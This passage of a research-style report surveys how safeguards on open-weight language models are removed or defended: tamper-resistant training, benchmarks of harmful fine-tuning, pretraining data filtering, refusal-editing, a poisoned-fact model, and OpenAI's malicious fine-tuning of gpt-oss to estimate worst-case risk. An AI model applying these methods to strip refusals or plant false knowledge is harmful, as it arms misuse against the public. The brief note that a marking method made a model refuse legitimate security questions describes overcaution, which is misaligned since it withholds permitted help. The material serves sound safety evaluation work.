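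INSEP's developers ran this comparison themselves and did not include longer refusals. The attackers' example requests largely overlapped with those used to train INSEP, and no attacker searched for a new direction in the defended model. The tests also did not cover fine-tuning, which a user could try if editing failed to remove the refusals.

### Training safeguards to survive later changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to withstand fine-tuning as well. In one approach, the developer's training program repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, checks how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the weights so that more of it would survive. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and reported that it was the first to withstand the paper's tests, both for restricting weapons-related knowledge and for preserving refusals.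 Circuit breaking, another 2024 method, trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful text.

Such defences have done much worse when other researchers tested them. Casper and colleagues note that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but in outside tests the best methods lasted only several hundred steps (updates of the weights). Casper and colleagues also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the amount needed.

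In *TamperBench*, the most systematic of these tests, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. At least one attack raised each model's compliance score above 0.74.

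TAR helped a little, lowering the worst result for Llama 3 8B by 0.12 from 0.88 without a defence. But even before any attack, the TAR version answered only about 18 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 45 per cent for the original, so few people would choose it for ordinary work. Worse formatting explains 8 percentage points of the drop in accuracy, and wrong answers explain the rest.

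Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences from scratch on three models, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack, in which only a small share of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced the harm score of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training could therefore still help a company avoid accidentally weakening a model's refusals when fine-tuning it on company documents.

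Some recent proposals protect part of the model from being changed. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes that the developer locks a small, safety-critical set of weights, for example by encrypting them, and leaves the rest open for fine-tuning. It excludes attackers who delete, bypass or replace the locked part, because it assumes this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That assumption is the main weakness when the model is fully downloadable. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet demonstrated this kind of encryption on a leading model.

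### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training hides knowledge that a model already has, but a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They removed documents on biology topics that could be relevant to weapons, and measured the effect with public test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it.

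The filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for words from a list. About 91 per cent of documents contained too few of these words to need a closer look and stayed in the training data. A small language model then judges whether each of the other documents covers the unwanted topics or only ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The strict one skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of those in the main part of training. The milder one used both stages for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed 5.0 per cent of documents instead of 9.4. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, and the models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The greater drawback is that filtering also removes harmless biology text.

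Measuring ignorance was difficult because a model could score above chance on the original test without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

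The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking and similar methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

The 300 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text, and the fine-tuning took 17 hours on two data-centre processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. Creating the public test questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

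Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of the relevant paper. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also gave it the abstract. Anyone who can find the right document can also read it, which limits how much such a model adds, but a capable model might combine many documents better than a beginner could.

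### How well filtering has held up since

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes single tokens instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the harmless text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), these experiments used models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in the larger ones. If this trend continues at greater sizes, filtering would be most useful for the largest models, which need it most.

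Another approach keeps the data but confines what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated this way took as many fine-tuning steps to regain the knowledge as a model trained on strictly filtered data. The developer could also keep a version with those weights intact for approved users. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether the text that filtering excludes could instead be used during the main training to make the model harder to teach that subject later.

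*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions how much of the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* comes from missing knowledge. Rearranging some attention weights in the unfiltered model left its outputs unchanged, but the attack progressed more slowly on it than on a filtered model. The finding applies to one set of attacks with a limited budget, but it shows that slow relearning does not prove a model lacks the knowledge, since the arrangement of the weights can also slow relearning.

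Removing only some of the hazardous material from training data may achieve little. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for such material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. A model can probably learn most of the same facts from half as many documents, so a filter has to remove nearly all of the hazardous documents.

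The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime requires no particular facts. A filtered model therefore still needs refusal training.

### Why editing cannot recover missing knowledge

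Directional ablation works only with what a model already contains, so it cannot recover a fact the model never learned. Steering has the same limit when its direction comes from the model itself.

Other edits can add something new to a model, but only if the editor already has it. Mithril Security had to choose the false answer it wrote into PoisonGPT, and the agents that wrote multiplication into Qwen could already multiply. A capability transplant needs a second model that contains the knowledge. Filtering therefore means an attacker has to find and supply the dangerous information, which is harder than unlocking information already in the model.

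This protection depends on the knowledge being absent. Filters miss some documents, and Casper and colleagues point out that models can sometimes infer general facts from scattered information. It is still unclear whether a model could piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that each look harmless.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Biology is convenient to filter because a general-purpose model can do most of its work without advanced virology. Hacking knowledge overlaps much more with the work people want a model to do. A page explaining how a program can accidentally write beyond its own memory helps attackers find that mistake, but it also helps programmers avoid it. If a developer removed every such page, the model would probably write less secure code and be worse at fixing faults.

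*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which studies a related method, supports this concern. The method puts a special marker in front of hazardous sentences in the training text instead of deleting them. For biology, general encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's other knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers had to add 4,173 documents from the field, because harmless security knowledge is so similar to the hazardous kind that the model tended to refuse legitimate questions. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security skills as an unsolved problem.

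Hacking also relies less on isolated facts. Exploiting an unknown flaw requires reading code, forming a guess, testing it and trying again, as a programmer does when looking for a bug. A model that is good at programming already has much of this skill, and a list of forbidden words would not remove it.

Developers have more control over later training. A developer planning an open-weight release could leave out the kind of practice at finding vulnerabilities that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3. The model could still program. A well-funded group could add the practice, but most users could not.

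### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Every defence has limits, so a developer needs to know how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find this out before releasing gpt-oss-120b. The researchers considered an attacker with skilled staff, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train the model much further but could not build one like it from scratch.

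They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without lowering its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialised data with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they used 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. The trained version was generally more capable than the other open-weight models, though often only slightly.

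The hacking version barely improved. The original had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals had no effect. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. It solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges.

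The test could have understated or overstated the danger of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they used fairly simple tools. But they also did not give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The hacking result is out of date as a guide to other models. A year later, further training produced large gains in hacking for GLM-5.3, perhaps because its base model was better at long tasks.

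### What a release test should include now

OpenAI focused its test on a well-funded attacker who trains the model. People with little money or expertise can now edit models and combine those edits with other changes. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the full range of modifications, including fine-tuning, steering, editing, merging and compression. The table shows how their advice applies to the cases in the earlier sections.

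| Version to test | Reason |
|---|---|
| Refusals edited out | Many people can make such a copy, and others can download it |
| Steered or merged with related models | Even a weaker model can help bring out latent abilities |
| Fine-tuned in a dangerous field | This shows what a well-funded group could add |
| Given search and other tools | Users can supply knowledge that the developer filtered out |
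| Compressed | Many people run models this way, and compression can weaken safeguards |

The developer should judge the release by the highest score among these versions, and treat even that as a minimum, since someone else may find a better method. Suppose a model completes 5 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks as released, because it refuses most of them. It completes 40 per cent with its refusals edited out, 48 per cent with search tools as well, and 52 per cent after fine-tuning. The edit, which needs no training, accounts for 35 of the 47 added points, so a developer that tested only fine-tuning would find most of the danger but would not learn how easily others could reach it.

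Making the edited copy takes little computation compared with running the tests again. The testers also have to check that each modified model still works. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmful compliance in Qwen3-8B without limiting damage to the model, one version's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model this damaged may comply with any request but be little help with difficult tasks.

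To compare a model fairly with those already available, testers should modify rival models in the same way. They also need to consider releases together, because Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of models could each add only a little risk and still reach a dangerous level. Because anyone can apply future methods to weights that are already public, a developer needs a larger safety margin for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

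### What developers report

Few developers have published tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. The developers of six models mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety, usually briefly. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release, and only OpenAI reported testing modified versions. Some other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

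In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework that sets a higher standard. Z.ai is one of the two organisations behind it. The framework recommends a full open release only if the risk remains acceptable for versions that others have edited or maliciously fine-tuned. Riskier models would go first to approved users or be available only through a hosted service, and the developer would suspend the release of any model that crossed a red line, such as one for cyber attacks or biological threats.

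The framework presents GLM-5.3's delayed release as an example of this approach, but it gives no results for modified versions of the model. About a month after the weights came out, the public learned from Anthropic, a competitor, how GLM-5.3 behaves with its refusals removed. Z.ai could have made the same edit and published its findings before the release, when it could still have kept the weights private.
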